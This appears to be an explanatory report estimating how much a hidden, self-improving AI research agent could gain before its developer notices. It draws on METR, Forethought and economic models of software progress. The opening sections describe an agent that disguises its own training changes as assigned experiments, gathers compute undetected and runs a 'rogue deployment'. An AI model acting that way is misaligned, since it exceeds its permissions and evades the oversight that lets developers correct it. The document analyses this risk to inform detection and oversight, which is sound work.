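# Detection latency and capability lead: how much a hidden self-improving AI could gain before it is noticed

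## What detection latency and capability lead mean

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) also use it to do their research. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, write code, run experiments and help train the next models. Detection latency is the time between when one of these agents secretly starts improving AI for its own purposes and when the company finds out. Capability lead is how far the agent's secret work would be ahead of the company's known systems by then.

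Suppose an agent with access to a developer's computers starts working on its own successor without being noticed. It tests changes to the training method in jobs that look like its assigned experiments, keeps the changes that work, and uses the improved model to carry out the next round. The developer finds out four weeks later. How much progress the agent has made by then depends mostly on how fast it does research, how much computing power it can use undetected, and whether each improvement speeds up the next.

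The case is hypothetical, though parts of it may already be possible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months.

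A rogue deployment could serve many ends, including theft and sabotage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a version closer to the case above, in which a developer unknowingly uses a scheming AI, one that covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, to automate its research, and the AI gathers resources undetected. Such a system is running a hidden loop when it does AI research to improve itself or a successor without its developer's knowledge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that improvement can run through an arrangement of agents, automated evaluators, hardware and people, so a loop need not be a single program rewriting its own code. The defining feature is that the results of one cycle add to the capacity for the next, which means one secret tweak to a training script would not qualify.

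### From first trace to decision

Detection latency is the time from the start of the hidden loop until the people able to stop it understand what is happening. The loop first has to leave a trace, such as an entry in a job log or a copy of a model where there should be none. A monitoring program or a colleague then has to notice the trace and raise an alert, and someone has to recognise what the alert means. The time those in charge then take to decide to stop the loop is not strictly part of latency, but it should be counted too because the loop keeps running in the meantime.

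The stages can differ greatly in length. Computing jobs write to logs, so a first trace may appear on the first day. An alert is harder to get, because an agent whose ordinary job is AI research leaves much the same records when it works for itself. In the four-week case, a trace might appear on day one and an alert at the end of the first week. An analyst might then spend two weeks wrongly attributing the alert to a badly configured experiment, and a week of argument might follow before managers shut the jobs down. A faster monitoring program would shorten only the first week.

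Recognition can be slow even when nobody is hiding anything. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, with a section on automated research. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But nearly four months after that date, and with extensive access to internal data, it could conclude only that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

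The gain is how much more capable a hidden system is when its self-improvement loop stops than when the loop began. The capability lead is how much more capable the system is at that point than the visible frontier, which is the most capable AI that the developer knows it has. An agent that starts from a weaker model may gain a lot and still be behind the frontier.

The visible frontier also includes models that a developer has trained but not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, between July and October 2026 Anthropic completed training runs for three models that it had not released by early November. An outsider who compared a hidden system with public products would therefore overstate the system's lead over the developer.

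### Software progress and effective compute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs that developers use to improve AI systems, which are more computing power ("compute"), better algorithms, and more or better data. Hardware progress means more chips or better ones. Software progress means better performance from the same amount of hardware, through improvements in algorithms, data and methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same distinction with two ratios, arithmetic operations per dollar for hardware and performance per operation for algorithms.

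*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In the paper's example, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about nine and a half times in seven years. This gives a doubling time, the time software takes to become twice as efficient, of about nine months.

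Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. A developer that doubles both its chips and its software efficiency has four times the effective compute. A hidden self-improvement loop raises effective compute mostly by improving software.

Time limits a hidden AI's options as much as secrecy does. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, compares how long different routes to better AI take. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and refinements after the main training run take much less. Turning a better chip design into finished chips takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years. An agent with four weeks and no legitimate budget can work on software or take a larger share of existing chips.

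### The gain at constant speed

If the hidden research runs at a constant speed, the calculation works like compound interest:

gain = 2^(L × f / D)

L is the latency, including any wait for a decision, and D is the ordinary doubling time of software, in the same unit. The initial speed-up, f, is how many times faster software progresses once AI does the research, compared with the recent pace. L × f is therefore the time that the progress made during the latency would have taken at the recent pace, and dividing it by D gives the number of doublings.

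In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden assume a doubling time of three months, or 13 weeks. If a hidden loop runs at the ordinary pace (f = 1) for four weeks before it is noticed, it completes 4/13 of a doubling, and its software becomes about 1.24 times as efficient. At twice that pace, the software becomes about 1.5 times as efficient. At eight times the ordinary pace, the loop completes nearly two and a half doublings, and the software becomes about 5.5 times as efficient.

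The factor of 5.5 at eightfold speed means the software gain is as useful as having 5.5 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, not that the AI is 5.5 times as intelligent. In Forethought's simplest definition, software doubles when the same compute can run twice as many copies of the AI, and the paper converts gains in ability or thinking speed into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. The gain equals 32 weeks of ordinary software progress, or about 16 weeks of overall AI progress, since the paper attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute.

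Everything here rests on D, and estimates of it are far apart. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues of eight months and itself arrives at an improvement of only about 2.1 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. It found yearly reductions anywhere from 2 to 400 times, with a median around 10, and called the method quite unreliable. The formula gives these gains for a latency of four weeks:

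| Source of the estimate | Software improvement per year | Doubling time | Gain at ordinary pace | Gain at double speed | Gain at eightfold speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 16 times | 3 months | 1.24 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10 times | 3.6 months | 1.19 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 8 months | 1.08 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 times | 11 months | 1.06 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

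The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The slower ones concern the compute needed for training, while Forethought's "software" also covers greater ability and improvements made after training. Forethought estimates that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of software, and adds another 45% for improvements made after training. Applying both conversions to the eight-month figure gives a doubling time of a little under three months. Three months is therefore a defensible value for software in Forethought's broad sense, but much too short for training efficiency alone.

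The value of f is no more certain. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8, for a company that has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. A hidden loop might be much smaller than that.

The best evidence for present conditions comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As The Indian Express reports, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. If compute growth supplies half of progress and did not speed up, software progress must have run at about 2.8 times its old pace for the total to reach 1.9. If the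 doubling time at the old pace was three months, four weeks at the faster pace would give a gain of about 1.8 times.

That estimate describes a whole company, with people in charge and all of its compute in use. It is also hard to check. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

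### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is feedback. Holding f constant assumes that the improved AI does research no faster than the one it replaced, which is an odd assumption for a self-improving AI. With feedback included, whether progress accelerates or slows depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates even with compute fixed.

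Feedback also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models an improvement as raising research productivity only after a delay, and part of the gain may be lost. If a full training run takes three months, a loop that lasts four weeks cannot finish one. It can fine-tune an existing model, write better tools around it or train a small model, but its other discoveries have no effect until somebody trains a model with them. The formula leaves out this delay, which makes its results less realistic at high speeds. With f at 32, the top of Forethought's range, it gives a factor of about 920 in four weeks, with each doubling taking less than three days.

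The formula also doesn't account for a hidden loop's limited compute. The loop has only its compute share, the fraction of the developer's compute that it uses, and a larger share is harder to hide. Better methods may not make up for a small share. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of compute, so a method that helps a lot in a large training run may help little in a small secret one.

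The formula takes a single latency, but nobody knows beforehand when detection will come. Because the gain grows exponentially, detection that comes later than average raises the expected gain more than equally early detection lowers it. Suppose a developer is equally likely to catch the loop after one week or after seven, an average of four weeks. At eightfold speed the two gains are about 1.5 and 20, so the expected gain is nearly 11, about twice the 5.5 calculated from the average latency. At the ordinary pace, the difference between the two calculations is negligible.

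The formula also leaves out everyone else's progress. During those four weeks, the developer's own researchers keep working, with AI assistance of their own, and the visible frontier advances. The hidden system's lead will therefore usually be smaller than the gain the formula gives.

There are three views on how much these omissions matter. The first is that a few weeks of delay matters little, because a hidden loop has little compute and AI research does not yet speed itself up enough. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues gives this view some support. They find that current feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening. The second view is that weeks of delay amount to months of progress, because automated research could run several times faster than today's. Forethought expects such a speedup, giving a probability of about 60% that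 software improvements alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. The third view is that a few weeks can be decisive. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a system that finds a fundamental improvement might reach superintelligent capabilities within weeks, while people need days or weeks just to understand a threat and coordinate a response.

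## The case that a few weeks of delay cost little

Without the people who now steer AI research, an AI agent that started a hidden self-improvement loop today would have to choose its own questions, judge its own results and recognise its own dead ends. Current agents are poor at all of this. Any improvement the agent did find would do little to speed up the search for the next one. On this view, a hidden loop runs no faster than ordinary research, so four weeks without detection would gain it at most four weeks of ordinary progress.

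The view includes a claim about feedback and a claim about speed, which need separate evidence. A loop with no feedback could still be dangerous if it ran at ten times the ordinary pace from its first day.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues have built a model for measuring the feedback. In it, algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine an AI system's capability. Human researchers and AI systems then improve efficiency further, and they do so faster when the AI is more capable. Cunningham and colleagues call this cycle the core feedback loop.

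Each link in the loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If a 1% rise in capability makes improvements arrive 0.5% faster, the elasticity of that link is 0.5. The loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, so one weak link can make the whole loop weak. For example, elasticities of 2 and 0.1 give a strength of only 0.2.

Efficiency also affects research directly, whoever does the research. Old discoveries can help with new ones, but they can also leave only the harder problems unsolved. The model adds this direct effect to the core loop:

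total feedback = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new improvements)

If the total is above 1, efficiency grows faster and faster even with compute and the number of human researchers fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. At 1, the growth rate is steady. Below 1, growth slows unless somebody adds researchers or compute. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect alone has been well below 1, so the core loop would have to make up the difference for the total to reach 1.

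To put numbers on the condition, they rewrite it as a product:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research, which plays the same role as r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score. Models have gained about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues treat a gain in efficiency as equivalent to a gain in compute, so doubling efficiency is worth about 4.5 points.

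They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining effect, that of capability on research effort, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, one more ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, differ by one point, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research 15% more productive.

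### Where the estimate of 9% comes from

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. Their calculation starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, in a survey published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

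If each point raises research effort by 9%, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency raise it by nearly half. But with a return to research of 1, effort has to double to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Progress therefore slows unless the company adds people or chips.

Over four weeks, the feedback has little effect. Efficiency that triples every year grows by about 9% in that time, which adds just over half an ECI point. That gain makes research about 5% more productive, but keeping the loop at the same pace takes 9% more effort, so the loop ends the four weeks slightly slower than it began.

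The evidence behind the 9% is weak. The engineers were guessing at their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Faster engineers also don't speed up research in proportion, because research needs more than labour. METR's recent assessment suggests how far such guesses can be from results. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive on average, while benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before. If the fourfold gain is similarly inflated, the feedback is weaker than 9%.

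However, a different estimate of efficiency growth could reverse this result. The assumption that efficiency triples every year comes from a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the long first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold growth a year for the whole training process. If efficiency grows tenfold while research effort triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed.

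The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe it is rising. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers half the time in comparisons of research decisions, and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

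METR's polls suggest the same, since the twelvefold figure was double what Anthropic's staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Under Cunningham and colleagues' method, a doubling would meet the threshold if the two models were less than about 4.5 ECI points apart. That inference relies on the same sort of guesswork as the 9% figure.

A loop that crossed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues think there will likely be growth spurts, in which AI speeds up some parts of research and then runs out of easy gains there. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model on its chips is already at 50% of its maximum efficiency, better code can at most double that efficiency. After that, progress depends on the parts of research that AI has not sped up.

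### What agents achieve without people

Weak feedback keeps a loop from accelerating, but the loop could still be fast from the start. At eight times the ordinary pace, it would gain about 4.4 ECI points in four weeks on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. A few weeks of delay therefore matters little only if hidden research is also slow. One reason to expect this is that much of the acceleration at Anthropic came from people using AI as a research assistant, and a hidden loop would have no such people. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic also wrote that METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

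Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how well agents do research without help. They took the research questions from two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference, with $3,000 for model calls, further credit for chips to run experiments, and full web access. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

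The human reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering without help and proposed directions that closely resembled those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets, then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent.

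Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question.

A hidden loop would not need a reviewer's approval, though. It could choose a target that a program can score, such as training speed, and keep every change that raised the score. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, including the training of small models comparable to GPT-2. But Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and found improvements cheaply only at first. Their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars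 of spending, while returns to spending on human labour held up much better. A hidden loop that followed this pattern might use up the easy improvements in its first days and gain little in the following weeks.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, bases a similar case on the companies' internal data. OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas Mythos Preview reached that rate on METR's coding tasks of about three hours. The OpenAI models' results in July were no better than those of the first seven months as a whole. In Anthropic's data, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but completed none autonomously.

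Low reliability matters because research consists of long chains of tasks. If an agent succeeds at each 15-minute step 80% of the time and never recovers from a failure, it completes ten steps only about 11% of the time. This overstates the difficulty because real agents can retry, but only when the agent, another system or a person notices the failure.

Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9% and 15% imply that less than twice the current strength would be enough. Another formula in their paper can produce a gap as large as Naam's. It multiplies the share of research spending used to run AI models by the value of one ECI point. One point is equivalent to about 15 to 30% more AI researchers, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues call out of date. If a tenth of the spending went on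 running AI, one point would add only 1.5 to 3% to research effort, a tenth to a fifth of the 15% needed. The companies have not published the real share.

Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, according to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a later post on the same blog. METR's November assessment contradicts him, but outsiders had reason to miss the change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says that the scores of released models alone could still fit a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

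### The limit set by experiments

Faster researchers help less if experiments take as long as before. Erdil and Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that a software intelligence explosion would stall for this reason. They would give such an explosion about even odds if research needed only thinking, but it also needs data from experiments, which require compute. Software progress in AI and compute for experiments have both grown three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that compute matters, though the similar growth rates don't show how much.

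The timing of the stall depends on how well extra thinking can replace missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, adding more of one input achieves less and less unless the other grows too. Erdil and Barnett take a value of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they say, a software explosion would stall before efficiency had grown tenfold. They know of no good estimate for AI research and cannot rule out a value of 1 or more. In reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that a somewhat looser limit would still allow software progress at up to about 30 times its current pace.

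A limit like this protects more against a loop that runs for a year than against one that runs for a month. Tenfold growth in efficiency is about 3.3 doublings, or ten months of ordinary software progress at Forethought's doubling time of three months. In the earlier eightfold example, efficiency grows 5.5 times in four weeks, so the developer would catch the loop before it reached the ceiling. Scarce compute would slow the loop before it got that far, but Erdil and Barnett's argument allows for a loss of several months.

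A hidden loop would have only a small share of compute, so it would probably run short of experiments sooner than a whole company would. A team at the University of Chicago found, in a review that appears in Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, that the largest past algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this may partly be because researchers had ever more compute, which gave them good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. An AI with a fixed amount might instead look for methods that make better use of small training runs.

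### Whether today's averages apply to a later system

The main objection to the slow view is that most of its evidence comes from research in which people still do part of the work. Suppose people do a tenth of the work on each improvement, at the same speed as before. If AI does the other nine tenths 10 times as fast, research overall runs about 5 times as fast. If AI does its share 100 times as fast, research still runs only about 9 times as fast, because the human work now takes up most of the time. Once AI can do the last tenth as well, the same tenfold increase in AI speed takes research from 10 times the old speed to 100 times. An estimate based on research that still involved people would miss most of that gain.

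Cunningham and colleagues' formula based on spending shows a milder version of the same effect. As AI takes over work from people, a larger share of research spending goes on running AI. If that share is one half, each ECI point would raise research effort by 7.5 to 15%, compared with 1.5 to 3% if it is one tenth. Only the top of the higher range comes close to the threshold, so full automation could make the feedback several times stronger and still leave it too weak to sustain itself. The formula leaves out the feedback that arises because better software lets the same chips run more agents. Cunningham and colleagues show that this extra feedback could push the total above 1 even when the core loop falls short, although the NanoGPT results suggest that the extra feedback is weak for now.

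The objection matters especially for hidden loops, because only a system that no longer needs people could run one well. An agent that cannot tell when an idea has failed will not get far alone in four weeks. The two rejected papers are good evidence about that agent, but they provide little evidence about a successor that has learned to judge its own results.

People disagree about how soon such a successor might arrive. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI research to follow mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but, by his account, solved a famous open problem this year. Naam thinks mathematics is a special case because machines can check the answers, and he sees no reason to assume the skill will carry over to judgment in other fields. Most of the failures that Kirgis and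 colleagues recorded were failures of judgment, which supports his view.

The Indian Express reports that METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role at Anthropic, and that it found no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that finding. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) is more cautious. It says that AI that designs its own successor without people is not here yet and is not inevitable.

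## The case that weeks of delay amount to months of progress

Figures from today's teams of people and AI no longer apply once AI can do its research without people. Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought starts at that point, when a developer deploys a fully automated research workforce. The developer's AI software then improves on fixed compute until it can improve no further. Davidson and Houlden's estimate falls between the views of people who doubt that AI research could speed itself up much and people who expect superintelligence within days or weeks. With their median values, four weeks of this self-improvement would produce about as much progress as AI as a whole recently made in four months.

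### The workforce and its working conditions

Davidson and Houlden consider a workforce with 30 AIs for each human researcher, with every AI thinking 30 times as fast as a human. It would do 900 times as much thinking as the people it replaces. A company with 1,000 researchers would have the equivalent of 900,000, each as capable as its average researcher rather than its best.

The choice of 30 is a compromise. A weaker system would start the process earlier and more gradually. Growth in compute would then matter more, and the model leaves it out. A much stronger system could exist only after a good part of the acceleration had already happened.

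A large developer could probably run such a workforce. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems do.

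In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, the company has this workforce do all its AI research. Nobody pauses the work to understand a result, check its safety or take legal advice. Compute stays constant, and each doubling of effective compute keeps improving AI by as much as it has in recent years.

The model assumes that the loop never pauses and has all of the company's compute. A hidden loop would never wait for a safety review, because nobody would know to review it, but taking all the compute would halt the company's own projects and reveal the loop. The model's results therefore overstate what a hidden loop could do with the same AI.

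### How one doubling affects the next

Davidson and Houlden describe software progress with three equations from the economics of growth:

rate of change of S = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1−α)

L = d × S

S is the level of software. R is the research input, which combines cognitive labour (L) with compute for experiments (C). The last equation creates a feedback loop, because when AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to S. The constants a, b, c and d only set the starting speed.

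The exponents determine what happens afterwards:

- λ (lambda) measures how much it helps to do more research in parallel. At 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. Below 1, some of the effort goes into duplicated work.
- β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.
- α (alpha) is the weight of thinking relative to experiments. At the median value of 0.5, doubling the labour without adding compute raises the research input by about 41%.

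In these equations, extra thinking can make up for scarce experiments at any scale, though less and less efficiently. The elasticity of substitution, introduced in the previous section, is 1 here, whereas Erdil and Barnett's value of 0.7 leads to a stall.

With compute fixed, better software affects its own growth in two opposite ways. It supplies more labour, which speeds progress up, and it leaves harder problems, which slow progress down. Each doubling of software therefore changes the time needed for the next one by a factor of 2^(β − λα). Davidson and Houlden rewrite this in terms of r, the returns to software research, because r is easier to estimate from past data:

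next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is λα, the benefit of extra parallel labour when compute is fixed, and r is λα/β. If r is 1, every doubling takes as long as the one before. When p is 0.3, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last if r is 1.2, and 37% more if r is 0.4.

If r stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. To prevent this, Davidson and Houlden assume a limit on how good software can get. They lower r by the same amount after every doubling, so it reaches zero at the limit. They admit this could be very wrong in either direction, since returns might collapse early or hold up until software is almost at the limit.

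### The values they chose

The simulation needs four inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | Initial speed-up of software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 to 32 | 8 |
| r | Returns to software research at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| p | Benefit of extra parallel labour with compute fixed | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Ceiling | Room for improvement in training efficiency | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) | 11 |

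The median f of 8 is far below 900 because parallel workers get in each other's way and experiments still need compute. Davidson and Houlden estimate f in several ways. Five AI researchers guessed that the system would make overall AI progress about 5 times as fast. If software normally supplies half of that progress, software progress would have to be 10 times as fast. Their answers about separate sources of speed, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied a factor of 28.

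The equations give a factor of 15. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds research up by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5, and having 30 times as many workers multiplies that by 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Davidson and Houlden lower the estimate to 8, partly because weaker AI systems will have found many of the easy improvements before this one exists. The correction is sensible, but the estimate still depends heavily on guesses by people who have never worked with such a system.

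The range for r comes from records of how efficiency improved as the number of researchers grew. Eth and Davidson had used the same records in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

To estimate the ceiling on efficiency gains, Davidson and Houlden assume that training the system takes about 10^28 arithmetic operations, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Training could then become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They allow 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for this gap. They add another 4 to 10 for gains beyond human efficiency, which they consider possible partly because people encounter very little data for the size of their brains.

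### Three years of progress in one

The simulation counts doublings of software, but Davidson and Houlden report the results in years of overall AI progress. They assume that software doubles every three months and supplies half of overall progress, so each year in the results equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings.

They ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from the ranges. The results, rounded to one significant figure, were:

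| Overall AI progress | Doublings of software | Probability within one year | Probability within four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 24 | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | 80 | About 20% | About 10% |

GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT were released about three years apart. In this scenario, AI would advance by a similar amount, starting from the level of an average researcher at a leading company.

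These probabilities can overstate how likely a hidden loop is to make that much progress before people discover it. Davidson and Houlden look for that much progress in any one-year or four-month period, and in an accelerating run the fastest period comes after the start. A hidden loop that people discover after four months has had only its first four months, so its chance of making three years of progress is at most 40%, even with all of the company's compute.

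In calculating the ceiling, Davidson and Houlden treat each tenfold increase in effective compute as one year of overall progress, because effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. In a footnote, they count that year as four doublings, but their other assumptions imply eight. With four, even the highest ceiling would be 64 doublings away, so no run could reach the 80 doublings that ten years of progress require. In the median case, three years of progress take about 43 weeks if the ceiling is calculated with four doublings a year, and about 32 weeks with eight.

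### What one, four and twelve weeks would gain

The conversion matters much less over a few weeks. In the median case, the first doubling takes about 1.6 weeks (13 divided by 8), and the rule gives the time for each later one. The table below sets p at 0.3 and uses the footnote's conversion, which puts the median ceiling 44 doublings away. The slow case uses the lowest values of both f and r. The last column shows how long AI progress from software and compute together would have taken, at its recent pace, to produce the same gain.

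| Case | Latency | Doublings of software | Gain in software | Equivalent overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (f = 8, r = 1.2) | 1 week | 0.6 | 1.5 times | 4 weeks |
| Median (f = 8, r = 1.2) | 4 weeks | 2.5 | 5.8 times | 16 weeks |
| Median (f = 8, r = 1.2) | 12 weeks | 8.1 | About 270 times | 53 weeks |
| Constant speed (f = 8) | 1 week | 0.6 | 1.5 times | 4 weeks |
| Constant speed (f = 8) | 4 weeks | 2.5 | 5.5 times | 16 weeks |
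| Constant speed (f = 8) | 12 weeks | 7.4 | About 170 times | 48 weeks |
| Slow (f = 2, r = 0.4) | 1 week | 0.15 | 1.1 times | 1 week |
| Slow (f = 2, r = 0.4) | 4 weeks | 0.6 | 1.5 times | 4 weeks |
| Slow (f = 2, r = 0.4) | 12 weeks | 1.6 | 3.1 times | 10.5 weeks |

With the median values, a four-week delay amounts to nearly four months of overall progress, and a twelve-week delay amounts to a year. Feedback adds almost nothing over four weeks. Over twelve weeks, it adds less than one doubling, or about five weeks of overall progress. Counting eight doublings to a year instead of four would raise the twelve-week figure only from 8.1 doublings to 8.2.

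In the slow case, the first view is right, and a four-week delay in detection gives the hidden AI four weeks of progress. Its software improves at twice the old pace, but that only makes up for the missing growth in compute, so the hidden loop moves no faster than AI as a whole used to. Present conditions look closer to this case than to the median one, since METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a factor of only about 2.8 even for a whole company.

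The system that Davidson and Houlden describe is unlikely to arrive all at once. In one variant of the model, AI's boost to research starts at 10% and grows to its full size over five years. At the start, a four-week delay would let software improve by a factor of about 1.3. By the end, if f had reached 8, the same delay would let it improve by a factor of about 5.5, even without feedback. A company whose detection time stayed the same would therefore lose more from the delay each year.

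### Why the starting speed matters most

Over a month, f affects progress much more than r does. With r at its median, raising f from 2 to 32 increases the progress of a four-week loop from 0.6 doublings to about 11. With f at its median, raising r from 0.4 to 3.6 increases it only from 2.1 doublings to 2.8. The effect of r is small because feedback acts through improvements the loop has already made, and at eightfold speed the loop completes only two doublings in four weeks.

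If the delay is only a month, it hardly matters whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration. A loop that starts fast would gain far more in that time than one that starts slowly, even if its feedback is much weaker. The previous section's evidence about unaided agents is therefore more directly relevant to how much an AI could gain during such a delay than that section's estimates of the feedback are.

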